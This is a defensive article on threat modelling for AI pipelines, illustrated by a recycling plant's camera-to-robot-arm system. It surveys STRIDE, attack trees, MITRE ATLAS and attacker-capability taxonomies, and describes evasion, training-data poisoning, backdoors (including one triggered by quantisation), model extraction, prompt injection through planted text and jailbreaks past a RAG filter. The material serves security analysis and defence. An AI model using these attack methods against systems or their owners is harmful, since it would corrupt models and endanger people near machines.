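# Threat modelling for AI pipelines spread across cloud, edge and cyber-physical systems

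## The pipeline and the vocabulary of threat modelling

In computer security, threat modelling means studying a description of a system to work out how someone could attack it. The resulting threat model is a structured statement of what needs protection, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. The practice developed around ordinary software, in good part at Microsoft from about 1999. AI systems add the AI pipeline, a chain of steps that ordinary software mostly lacks. People collect data, train a model on it and deploy the model, and then a program or a machine acts on the model's output. These steps often run far apart, in data centres, on small computers next to sensors, and inside machines that move things.

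### Four questions

Much current threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives them in this form:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

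Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which uses boxes for programs and data stores and arrows for the data that moves between them. Shostack accepts any drawing that gives everyone the same understanding of the system. He objects to rewording the question as "What are we building?", because that invites a team to reopen finished parts that are expensive to change.

The second question is deliberately loose. Specialists may work through a checklist such as STRIDE or a catalogue of attacks on AI such as ATLAS, but an executive who has heard of neither should still be able to answer. In answer to the third, a team can mitigate a threat, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. For example, a company that collects pictures of identity cards at sign-up and never looks at them again can eliminate the threats to them by no longer collecting them. Shostack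 uses the fourth to mean both "were we effective?" and "were we efficient?". Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, softened it to "a good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a change he thinks helps beginners but detracts somewhat from the long-term view.

One piece of his advice fits AI pipelines badly. He wants each team to model the part it is working on, since that is the part it can change. He acknowledges the concern about "compositional threats", which show up only when someone looks at several parts together, but replies that as the view widens, people can act on a smaller share of the analysis. That argument is reasonable for a phone app and its server, but less convincing when the parts belong to different companies and one company's output is another's training data.

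### Assets, threats and boundaries

An asset is anything an attacker may want to read, change or withhold. Datasets, model weights and passwords are obvious examples. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, add some that are easy to forget, including labels, client identities and audit logs. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) also lists servers and networks. For models that a provider hosts for others, *From Models to Services* (2026) adds computing time, billing and the model's behaviour, meaning the policies it should follow. Where a model steers a machine, control of the motor is also an asset.

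A vulnerability is a weakness that someone or something could exploit. It can lie outside the software. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes weak procedures and dependence on particular suppliers. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through the system. NIST's definition covers accidents as well as attacks. Its example is a server that goes offline, which could be caused by an outside attacker, a malicious or careless administrator, a hardware fault or a power cut. However, Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* warns that some security people say "threat" when they mean the attacker.

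An entry point is a place where an attacker can first read from, write to or disturb the pipeline. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes finding these places in the first step of a threat model. Web portals and network ports are typical entry points. *ThreatGPT* (2025), a paper on automating threat modelling, also lists physical access points, which matter much more for a camera on a pole than for a website.

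A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Tufts University gives as examples the line between the public internet and a private network and the line between two virtual machines on one computer. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication, to check who is calling, and authorisation, to check whether the caller has permission. Drawing the boundary on a diagram does not guarantee that anything checks the traffic. *From Models to Services* lists five trust boundaries for a hosted language model, and one of them has no enforcement point because the model receives three classes of input as tokens in a single sequence.

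A gateway computer in an unlocked cabinet illustrates all four terms. The model file on the gateway is an asset, the missing lock is a vulnerability, the service port is an entry point, and the threat is that someone replaces the file.

A risk assessment also estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. NIST treats risk as a function of those two quantities. For a deliberate attack, the likelihood over a stated period depends on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target. It combines the chance that someone tries with the chance that the attempt does damage. The threat model records that anyone who opens the cabinet can replace the model, while the risk assessment also requires knowing how many people pass the cabinet, whether any of them would want to replace the model, and what a day's stoppage would cost.

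NIST guidance does not separate threat modelling from risk assessment. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft that NIST was still planning to finalise in January 2025, calls its kind of threat modelling "a form of risk assessment", and NIST's risk guide makes identifying threats part of the assessment. Keeping the two apart still helps, because engineers can agree that a route exists while disagreeing widely about how often anyone would take it. If they start with those estimates, they may drop a route they consider unlikely before anyone has traced where it leads.

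### One photograph, from camera to robot arm

Suppose a recycling plant uses a robot arm to pick plastic bottles off a conveyor belt. A specialist firm, the integrator, installed the line and maintains the AI model. Ownership differs from plant to plant, but this arrangement is enough to follow a photograph of a crushed bottle through the pipeline.

1. Camera. The plant owns it. Light from the bottle crosses the physical-to-digital boundary, one of several that matter in *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents in future mobile networks. The camera can prove its identity to the next computer, but nobody can authenticate light. A person who lays a printed pattern on the belt has written to the pipeline without touching a computer.

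2. Edge preprocessing. A gateway on the factory floor crops the photograph and discards blurred ones. The plant leases this box from the integrator, which keeps remote access for maintenance, so the photograph passes from the plant's equipment to another firm's. Many cameras share the gateway. Dang and colleagues regard such collecting points as attractive targets for that reason.

3. Cloud storage. The photograph leaves the plant's network and crosses the edge-cloud boundary to disks that a cloud provider owns and the integrator rents. Other customers' data sits on the same infrastructure, with a boundary between tenants that only the provider can enforce. A contractor's staff then label the photograph "bottle", on their own computers, which makes one more crossing out and back.

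4. Training. The integrator runs the job on the provider's processors. The photograph joins thousands of others, and the model starts from weights that a third party trained and published. Those weights cross a supplier boundary: the integrator did not make them and has only the publisher's word for what went into them. Afterwards the photograph survives in the model only as a small influence on its weights. (Under federated learning, in which a server combines updates that many clients compute on their own data, the photograph would stay at the plant and an update would travel instead.)

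5. Model registry. The finished model goes into a store of approved versions, again on the cloud provider's hardware. The boundary here runs between the people who may train a model and the people who may release one. If the plant's devices install whatever the registry offers, write access to the registry amounts to write access to every arm.

6. Deployment. The model crosses the edge-cloud boundary in the other direction, down to the arm's on-board computer, which the plant owns. To make it fit, the integrator quantises it, which means storing each weight with less precision, for instance as an 8-bit integer where training used a 32-bit number. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, count this conversion as an attack surface, since researchers have built models in which the conversion itself sets off the bad behaviour. Tests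 on the full-precision model in the cloud may therefore miss it.

7. The device that acts. A new bottle comes down the belt, the model labels it, and the controller turns the label into a movement. The plant owns the arm, and the arm's manufacturer wrote the controller's firmware. This is the digital-to-physical boundary, where a wrong label becomes a wrong movement, possibly next to a person.

These steps fall into three tiers. The cloud is remote data-centre hardware that a provider runs and customers usually share. The edge consists of cameras, phones, gateways, on-board units and other computers near the source of the data. A cyber-physical system is one in which computation reads sensors and moves or controls physical things. A device can belong to two tiers, as the arm's on-board computer does. Some papers divide the edge further. Dang and colleagues separate clients and gateways from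 edge servers, and *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) describes a range from edge servers down to very limited sensors, with security settings that differ as much as the hardware.

### Five kinds of attack on a model

The NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the standard reference for the names of these attacks. Five terms are enough to begin with.

- Evasion is altering an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong output.
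- Poisoning is corrupting training data or model updates so that the trained model misbehaves.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Model extraction is copying a model's parameters or its function, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers.
- Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in the training data, often from how confident the model is about it.

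Smith and Ingram reproduce two well-known examples. In the first, an example of evasion, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus and the model labelled it an ostrich. In the second, a model mistook a stop sign with a small yellow square on it for a speed limit sign, because researchers had planted that association in its training data. The second case involves both poisoning and a backdoor, since the researchers poisoned the data to create the backdoor. An attacker who can edit the model's weights directly can create a backdoor without poisoning any data.

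The academic literature mostly describes mathematical methods for achieving these goals, and these methods depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, think that ordinary intrusion is often more practical, assuming the attacker has access to the system. That assumption matters a good deal, because a well-run data centre is hard to get into, while an attacker may be able to open a cabinet on a factory floor with a screwdriver.

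### What distribution changes

A company that trains a model in its own data centre can draw a diagram of the whole system. Dang and colleagues contrast this single administrative domain with learning across many devices, where the participants only partly trust one another. The recycling plant's pipeline already involves six parties: the plant itself, the integrator, the cloud provider, the labelling contractor, the publisher of the original weights and the arm's manufacturer. Each would draw a different diagram of what it is working on, and each has to decide how far to trust the others. A cloud provider might be fully trustworthy, partly under an attacker's control, or "honest but curious", meaning it follows the rules but reads whatever it can. The choice of defence depends on which of these the team assumes.

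Many of those diagrams will have blank areas. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure probably represents 14 people and can't be generalised to the whole industry. Plexal and GCSCC's explanation is plausible even without the figure. A firm that buys a ready-made AI service gets the data, training and hosting in one bundle, and sees little of how the supplier made or maintains them. A threat model can only include assumptions about the supplier for these parts, and should label them as assumptions.

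Attackers can also physically reach edge devices. A threat model for a cloud service can often leave the data centre's physical security to the provider. *Trustworthy Edge AI* describes many edge devices as operating in surroundings that are at best partly trusted, where an attacker may access the device directly or manipulate its sensor inputs. Dang and colleagues list theft, altered firmware, false sensor signals, radio jamming and the replay of old readings as threats. Many of these devices run on batteries or get security updates late, which limits how well they can be protected.

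Attackers also choose among the tiers. They respond to safeguards by changing their timing, target, resources or method, which NIST calls "threat shifting", and they tend to take the path of least resistance. If the integrator locks down its cloud storage, the gateway becomes the better target. NIST also observes that attackers can reach some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, and concludes that it is more useful to study vulnerabilities together than singly. This is a reason not to model each part alone, though Shostack's complaint that nobody acts on the very wide view still stands. As a workable compromise, each team can model its own part and write down its assumptions about everything that enters it from outside. The plant can then read and dispute the integrator's assumption that the gateway sends only genuine photographs.

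Feedback is the change that a simple diagram hides most easily. Plexal and GCSCC draw a loop of user input through their map of the supply chain. The recycling plant also has a loop, because the camera photographs what the arm sorts and the integrator trains the next version of the model on those photographs. If someone puts a sticker on a bottle and the model classifies it as a can, that is evasion, and the plant missorts one bottle. If the integrator then saves the photograph with the model's own label and nobody checks it, the sticker has also put a false example into the training data. One such example will probably have no effect, but a steady supply of them is poisoning, which the attacker can carry out without access to the cloud.

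## Methods for building a threat model

Most methods try to answer the second of Shostack's questions, "What can go wrong?", more systematically. They differ mainly in whether the analyst starts with a diagram of the system, a list of its data, something an attacker wants, or attacks that have already happened.

### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* describes it as the most mature of the popular methods. The analyst starts with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: outside people or systems, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. The analyst checks each element against six types of threat, whose initials give the method its name, and records the results in a table with a row for each element and a column for each type of threat.

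*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied STRIDE to a pedestrian detector for autonomous driving and gave all three of the detector's data stores the same set of likelihoods, which are in the last column below. The rest of the table is one STRIDE row, transposed, for the cloud store that holds the recycling plant's labelled photographs.

| Threat | Property at stake | What it could mean for the photographs | Likelihood for the detector's stores |
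|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone poses as the plant's gateway and uploads photographs | Low |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone with a labeller's stolen account changes "can" to "bottle" | Medium |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The same person deletes the log of the changes | Medium |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider copies the photographs, including any that show workers | Medium |
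| Denial of service | Availability | Someone deletes the store the night before a training run | Low |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An account that may only read photographs gains the right to alter them | Low |

Repudiation is a practical problem here. If the integrator can't tell which labels the stolen account changed, it may have to throw away the whole dataset.

To save time, analysts often skip spoofing and elevation of privilege for data stores, reasoning that a store does nothing by itself. This works as long as they also check the gateway and the labellers' computers as separate elements.

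### STRIDE on a pedestrian detector

Zhang and colleagues drew a diagram with 16 elements, which gave them 96 cells to fill in. They rated six cells as high likelihood. Five of these concern the point where raw images enter: spoofing and tampering for the source of the images, and spoofing, tampering and denial of service for the flow that carries them in. The sixth is denial of service against the deployed detector. They rated about half of the cells low, which is helpful for a team with limited time, though the ratings are Zhang and colleagues' own judgements.

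Evasion fits the table poorly. Zhang and colleagues classify adversarial examples, the altered images used in evasion, as spoofing of the image source, but spoofing ordinarily means taking on someone else's identity. If a pedestrian wears a jacket with a misleading pattern, the image still comes from the genuine camera and nobody has changed the file. An analyst who applies the definitions literally could therefore fill in all 96 cells without listing evasion.

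This team identified the threat from adversarial examples, apparently because a data scientist took part in the sessions. A security engineer ran them, the system's architect mapped the data flows, and the data scientist looked for weaknesses specific to machine learning. The team decided to train the detector on adversarial examples after the data scientist showed during a discussion that images computed with FGSM, a standard one-step method for generating such examples, fooled it.

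The team then tested a package of defences on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes from 27 cities, with 2,975 training images and 500 for validation. They measured the miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians that the detector overlooks, averaged over nine permitted levels of false alarm. For reasonably large and visible pedestrians, the undefended detector had a miss rate of 9.9% with no attack, 35.6% under FGSM, and 21.7% when the attack corrupted pedestrian labels in training with a probability of 10%. The defences reduced the two rates under attack to 14.9% and 12.8% respectively. With no attack, they raised the miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4% and the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

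These are good results for the defences, but they provide little evidence of how well STRIDE finds threats, because the team tested the detector only against attacks it had already identified in its analysis. This kind of experiment can't reveal a threat that the analysis missed.

### STRIDE-AI: starting from how data fails

Mauri and Damiani keep the six threats but reach them by another route. They ask how each asset could fail to do its job, which of six security properties the failure would break, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property. Their process has five steps:

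1. State the security properties that the system should have.
2. Survey the assets and their connections.
3. Select the assets that matter for the analysis.
4. List the threats that could break the properties.
5. Check whether known attacks show that the system is vulnerable to those threats.

The security properties needed new definitions. In ordinary software, availability means roughly that a service responds. For a model, Mauri and Damiani require outputs that are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a model that responds promptly with useless output counts as unavailable. Integrity means that unauthorised people can neither change the information nor add to it. Additions matter because someone can poison a dataset without altering existing records.

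Their definition of confidentiality compares two hypothetical models. One is trained on the original training set, and the other on a copy in which a random entry replaces one entry, *e*. The original model is confidential if someone who observes it in use can learn no more about *e* than someone who observes the other model.

Starting from failures helps an analyst find threats they might well miss if they saw only a box marked "data store". For example, developers use validation data to check a model during training, and often stop the training when the error on this data rises too far. Someone who modifies even one validation record may therefore raise the error falsely and cut the training short. This failure breaks integrity and availability, so the corresponding threats are tampering and denial of service.

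The method's worked example comes from a European renewable energy company that wanted to predict equipment failures. Sensors at power stations send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The company's own platform adds labels and streams the result to an outside platform, where the model trains. The relevant threats to this stream of training data are spoofing and tampering. An attacker could tamper with the data by adding false readings or by flipping the labels on genuine ones. The signatures rule out added readings, so the expert deletes that branch, but they don't protect the labels, which the company's platform adds after the logger signs the readings.

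Mauri and Damiani rank the two threats with DREAD, which scores each threat from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including damage and ease of exploitation. Tampering averages 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both rated medium. They acknowledge that DREAD scores are subjective and can be inconsistent, so the gap of 0.4 shouldn't decide which threat ranks higher, and the reasoning about signatures is more useful than the scores.

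The mapping also has gaps. For labelled data, Mauri and Damiani list only authenticity and integrity, even though their definition of confidentiality covers whether a model gives away its labelled training data. Membership inference exploits such leaks. A team that copied the row into its own analysis would miss this threat.

### Attack trees

The tampering analysis above is a small attack tree, a technique that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into subgoals until each item at the bottom is a single step. The attacker needs only one of the items directly below an OR node, but all of those directly below an AND node.

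Suppose someone wants the recycling plant's arm to treat anything with a certain sticker as a plastic bottle. The figures are invented and represent days of work.

- **Goal: the arm picks up stickered rubbish as bottles (AND)**
  - Put stickers on the rubbish: 1
  - Get a backdoor into the model (OR)
    - Replace the model on the arm's computer (AND)
      - Get onto the factory floor: 4
      - Prepare an altered model: 6
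    - Replace the model in the registry (AND)
      - Take over an account that can release models: 15
      - Prepare an altered model: 6
    - Corrupt the training data (AND)
      - Send stickered items down the belt for several weeks: 8
      - Get a labeller to mark them as bottles: 5

The calculation runs from the bottom of the tree up. The time for an AND node is the sum of the times for the items below it, and the time for an OR node is the shortest of them. The three ways to plant the backdoor therefore take 10, 21 and 13 days. The stickers add 1 day to the shortest of these, so the quickest path to the goal takes 11 days.

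Now suppose that the integrator signs its models and the arm's computer refuses unsigned ones. If defeating that check takes 20 days, replacing the model on the arm now takes 30. But the attacker can switch to corrupting the training data, which still takes 13 days. NIST calls this response "threat shifting". The quickest path through the whole attack rises from 11 days to 14, so the 20-day check adds only 3 days to it.

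The tree can only compare routes that someone thought to draw, and its estimates of effort are usually guesses. It also assumes that an attacker knows the easiest route and is equally able to take any route, while a dishonest labeller and an outside hacker would need very different amounts of effort. Analysts can vary the guesses to see whether the easiest route changes. In the example above, the arm's computer stays the easiest target unless its two steps together take more than 13 days. A tree is also awkward when one stolen password serves many goals, which is one reason analysts of large networks use attack graphs.

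### ATLAS and top-down analysis

An analyst can take branches from recorded attacks instead of inventing every one. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary intrusions. In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as initial access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A case study describes an incident or a research exercise as a sequence of techniques.

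ATLAS takes 14 of its tactics from ATT&CK, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page on the training site CyberDefenders. ATLAS adds AI model access, which covers reaching a model's weights or query interface, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing fast. The September 2025 data release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in the same release. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques, which probably includes the sub-techniques. Part of the growth comes from an expansion into language models and AI agents, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration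 with CTID and Industry*, along with a move to monthly releases. ATLAS also now grades techniques by the strength of the evidence for their use.

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), use the term "top-down analysis" for the usual way of working with such a catalogue. The analyst picks an attack and looks for weaknesses in the product that would allow each of its steps. If every step is possible, the attack is in scope.

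They object that each new attack means going through the product again. The growth of ATLAS partly supports this objection. A team that had worked through every technique in September 2025 would have had about 35 more to consider eight months later. They also point out that top-down analysis requires being able to inspect every place where a step could happen, and the owner of the recycling plant can't inspect the servers where a stranger trained the original weights.

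### Bottom-up analysis and the eight asset types

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose to turn the procedure round. The analyst starts with the weaknesses already in the threat model and records what each one would let an attacker do to an AI asset. Only then does the analyst compare these records with a list of attacks. They sort AI assets into eight types, illustrated here from the recycling plant:

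- Inputs: the photograph of an item on the belt.
- Outputs: the label "bottle".
- Output details or explanations: the confidence score that comes with the label. This type is separate from outputs because many attacks depend on such details.
- Datasets: the labelled photographs.
- Model parameters: the weights, the values inside the model as it runs, and the updates during training.
- Hyperparameters: choices such as the model's architecture or how fast it learns.
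- Validation or monitoring criteria: the accuracy that a new version must reach before release.
- Validation or monitoring results: the report on which items the model gets wrong, which would also tell an attacker where to push.

(The examples given in the paper for validation criteria are the same as those for inputs, presumably a copying error.)

For each asset, the analyst records one of nine attacker capabilities, ranging from reading or changing the whole asset to seeing how often the system uses it. Access to part of an asset usually gives weaker access to the whole. For example, if a dataset combines two sources, an attacker who controls one can add to the dataset but cannot read the rest.

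The other half of the method is a list of attacks, each with the least access that it requires. A backdoor planted through training data requires an attacker who can both add examples to the training set and later make small changes to inputs so that they contain the trigger. Feeding examples into the collection process is enough to meet the first requirement, so the list records that access, even though some versions of the attack involve breaking into the data store or the software that prepares each batch for training. If the list recorded the break-in instead, analysts would wrongly rule out the attack wherever the store was secure.

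Matching what each attack requires against what the product lets an attacker do gives a list of possible attacks, with the routes that enable them, and a list of impossible ones, with reasons. When someone publishes a new attack, the team adds its requirements and runs the match again without re-examining the product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have written software that does the matching. Another advantage is that specialists can work separately. A hardware engineer can record that a fault would let someone briefly alter the weights during use, without knowing which attacks on AI could exploit it.

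The published matching procedure checks only whether each requirement has a capability that satisfies it. A careless team could therefore combine a labeller's access to the data with a passer-by's access to the belt and report an attack that neither could carry out alone. Keeping a separate record for each kind of attacker prevents this error, and the paper recommends distinguishing between them. Collusion between the labeller and the passer-by then needs its own record.

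The eight types also leave out anything beyond the model's output, such as the arm's motor, and they omit credentials such as passwords and signing keys. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add credentials and the environment where the code runs in another of their examples, an AI programming assistant. For a machine that moves, the analyst has to add the physical effects.

The two approaches depend on each other, despite the argument between their supporters. Bottom-up matching can find only attacks already on the list, and people build that list by breaking down known attacks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues themselves recommend combining the two.

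### Writing down assumptions about suppliers

The bottom-up method is most useful for parts of the system the analyst can't inspect. For a component from outside, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues want the team to record what an attacker might have done to it before it arrived, in the same terms the team uses for its own assets. The team could assume by default that the attacker had full control, but if it assumed this about every outside component, it couldn't buy any. It may therefore assume the attacker had less control, if it gives a reason. The reasons they accept are records of where the component came from, the producer's reputation, and properties of the component itself, such as wide use and study by researchers.

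For the pretrained weights at the recycling plant, an entry might read: "An outsider could have added examples to the original training data. We assume that nobody altered the finished weights, because the publisher signs them and we check the signature." The matching step then treats the possible tampering with the training data like any other weakness, so the threat model still covers backdoors.

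These reasons aren't equally good. A signature shows that the weights are the ones the publisher released, but not that the training data was clean. Popularity is a weaker reason, because thousands of people can use a model without anyone checking it for a backdoor, and a popular model is a more attractive target for attackers. Even when a reason is weak, writing it down gives the plant's engineers a specific claim to challenge.

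### The Enterprise RAG case

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to Enterprise RAG, a design for answering employees' questions from company documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. They list seven assets, including the source documents, the users' questions and the database that holds the documents in searchable form. They conclude that to carry out a jailbreak, an attempt to make the model ignore its rules, an attacker must be able to write suitable questions, get past the filter in front of the model, and receive the unfiltered answer.

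The conclusion is that the design protects the documents and the database well, but that careful wording might get past the filter, so the team should concentrate on the filter. That is sensible, but many engineers would have guessed it without the method. The case study has no measurements and no second team that used another method. It also departs from the method's own terms, because "ability to bypass" a filter describes a successful attack, whereas the method is supposed to start from the access that a specific weakness gives. The example shows that people can carry out the procedure on a real design, but not that it finds more than STRIDE would.

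### How well the methods work

A fair test of a method measures both the share of reported threats that are valid (precision) and the share of valid threats that people find (recall). Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of valid threats, so researchers usually have experts draw up a reference list and compare the reported threats with it.

In an early study, *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had master's students apply STRIDE to a software system and compared the results with an expert analysis. Most of the threats the students listed were correct, but they missed more than half of those in the expert analysis. The exact rates wouldn't carry over to experienced analysts working on an AI pipeline, but the results are still a reason not to treat a filled-in STRIDE table as complete. Beginners seem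 likely to miss evasion, for example, because it has no natural place among the six categories.

Language models have made the first draft of a threat model much less work. These drafts should be judged by the same two numbers, how many of the listed threats don't apply and how many real threats are missing. A language model can easily produce fifty plausible threats for any diagram, which makes a draft look thorough and leaves the reviewer to remove the ones that don't apply. Missed threats are more worrying, because a reviewer who reads only the draft won't see them. It can help if human analysts make their own short list before they read the draft. An evaluation should also use systems whose threat models aren't public, since a language model may otherwise repeat an answer from its training data.

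### Where standards and laws require this analysis

Standards and legislation require threat analysis for some of these systems. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, calls for a threat analysis and risk assessment. IEC 62443-4-1, for products used in industrial control, requires developers to maintain an up-to-date threat model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to assess cybersecurity risks once its main duties apply.

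The cybersecurity article of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, corrupted pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act doesn't explicitly require a threat model, but a provider could hardly show which measures are appropriate without first working out who could carry out each attack and by what route. It doesn't prescribe STRIDE or any other method, so the team can choose its own.

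## What the attacker can reach, know and afford

For each kind of attacker, a threat model should record position, access, knowledge and resources. Position is the attacker's relationship to the pipeline, such as being a client, a supplier of data or models, an operator, an insider, or a person near the device. Access is what the attacker can read, change or withhold from that position. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, its training and its defences. Resources are the people, skills, time and money the attacker has.

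Papers often merge these four, which makes attackers hard to compare. A cleaner at the recycling plant can open the gateway's cabinet every night but may know nothing about neural networks. A researcher on another continent may have studied the published starting weights for years and still have no way to put anything on the belt. Calling either of them "strong" or "weak" leaves out what they can reach and what they know, and a defender needs to know both.

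### Position

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attackers who cooperate, lists eight roles in a pipeline: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. One company can fill several roles. At the recycling plant, the integrator trains, owns and deploys the model, so a dishonest employee of the integrator may start with the access of three roles. The plant is both a data owner and the client.

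The list has no role for a person who only stands near the machine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) comes closer to including one. It covers language models that plan and use tools, and counts the environment as one of six classes of actor, alongside developers, operators, users, other agents and suppliers. An outsider can plant text on a web page that the agent will read, and many agents treat that text as an instruction, although the environment deserves the least trust of the six. A printed pattern on the conveyor belt works in a similar way, since the camera records whatever passes under it.

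Chu also records whether the attacker gets one interaction or can sustain a long campaign. A visitor may have ten minutes beside the conveyor, while the integrator's maintenance account stays open for years.

### NIST's six capabilities

For predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), Vassilev and colleagues use six capabilities to describe what the attacker controls. The examples come from the recycling plant.

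| Capability | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some of the training examples | Someone with access to one camera's uploads adds staged photographs |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters, or sending malicious updates in federated learning | One of several plants that train together sends the server a corrupted update |
| Testing data control | Altering inputs to the deployed model | A visitor lays a printed pattern on the belt |
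| Source code control | Changing the training code or a library that it uses | The maintainer of an open-source library alters its random number generator |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and receiving predictions | A rival rents the integrator's hosted model and sends it thousands of photographs |
| Label limit | Having no say over the labels of poisoned examples | Someone drops odd items on the belt, but the contractor's staff label the photographs |

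The label limit defines "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker cannot control the labels of the poisoned examples.

Some attacks need more than one capability. For example, an attacker who plants a backdoor through training data must also control testing data. Attackers can also exploit control of the source code, particularly when the owner outsources training to someone with more computing power, much as the plant relies on the integrator. Query access alone is enough for an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that make the model run slowly or consume more power. This could be a nuisance in a data centre and a serious problem for a battery-powered sensor.

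The six capabilities mostly concern writing to the system or using it. Vassilev and colleagues add that even read access to the data, code or parameters may be crucial to a stronger attack. They treat knowledge as a separate dimension, and a thief who copies the model from the arm's computer without altering anything has gained knowledge.

### Three levels of knowledge

- White-box: the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. The integrator's engineer who ran the training job is in this position.
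- Grey-box: the attacker knows part of this. Someone who recognises which published weights the integrator started from knows the architecture but hasn't seen the finished weights.
- Black-box: the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what normal use reveals. A worker who drops items on the belt and watches which ones the arm picks is a black-box attacker.

The line between grey-box and white-box attackers differs between papers. The thief who copied the model has its architecture and weights, but none of the training photographs. Vassilev and colleagues would call this grey-box, while Duddu and colleagues would call it white-box because they record knowledge of the data separately. Two teams could therefore test against the same thief and report different levels, which is a good reason to write down what the attacker has.

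Even black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they see. Duddu and colleagues distinguish those who get only the final label from those who get the top few confidence scores, or all of them. An attacker watching the arm move learns only the label, but one who can see a diagnostic screen facing the factory floor might learn the scores as well.

Distributing a pipeline tends to let outsiders learn more about it. A client of a model that runs in the cloud sees only its answers. But if the integrator installs a copy on the arm's computer, anyone who can open that computer and read its storage can get the weights, unless the device encrypts them and protects the key.

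### Intel's nine capabilities

The term "training data control" covers both an attacker who can rewrite a whole dataset and one who can add only a single photograph. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues classify access more finely, dividing confidentiality into four types of read access and integrity into four types of write access, though they do not subdivide availability. They also specify which weaker capabilities come with a stronger one.

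| Capability | What the attacker can do to the asset | Weaker capabilities it also gives |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read all of it | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its use or effects | None |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | None |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it | Inspect, partially inspect, indirectly inspect, make limited changes, influence, contribute, and withhold by deleting it |
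| Make limited changes | Change only part of it, or only in certain ways | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read it | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Withhold | Prevent access to it | None |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat permission to change an asset as implying permission to read it, although a storage folder could let the gateway overwrite files that it can't read. They made such implications broad on purpose, so that analysts start with too many capabilities and remove those that don't apply.

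"Contribute" is the least familiar of the nine and probably the most important for AI. In ordinary software, an attacker who can add a record to a database but can't read or change the others often has little power. But an AI model learns from the added record or processes it as part of its input, which is enough for prompt injection, where planted text redirects a language model, and for some poisoning and backdoor attacks.

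Attackers can also turn a weak capability into a strong one. Suppose an attacker measures how long the arm's computer takes to process each image. This is only indirect inspection at first, but if the timings match those of a known architecture, the attacker learns the architecture, a hyperparameter that the integrator meant to hide. Code that takes the same time to run for every architecture would prevent this.

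### How access weakens along the pipeline

Under the rules that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use, access to part of an asset usually gives weaker access to the whole. Similarly, a capability over an upstream asset usually gives only influence over whatever the system derives from it.

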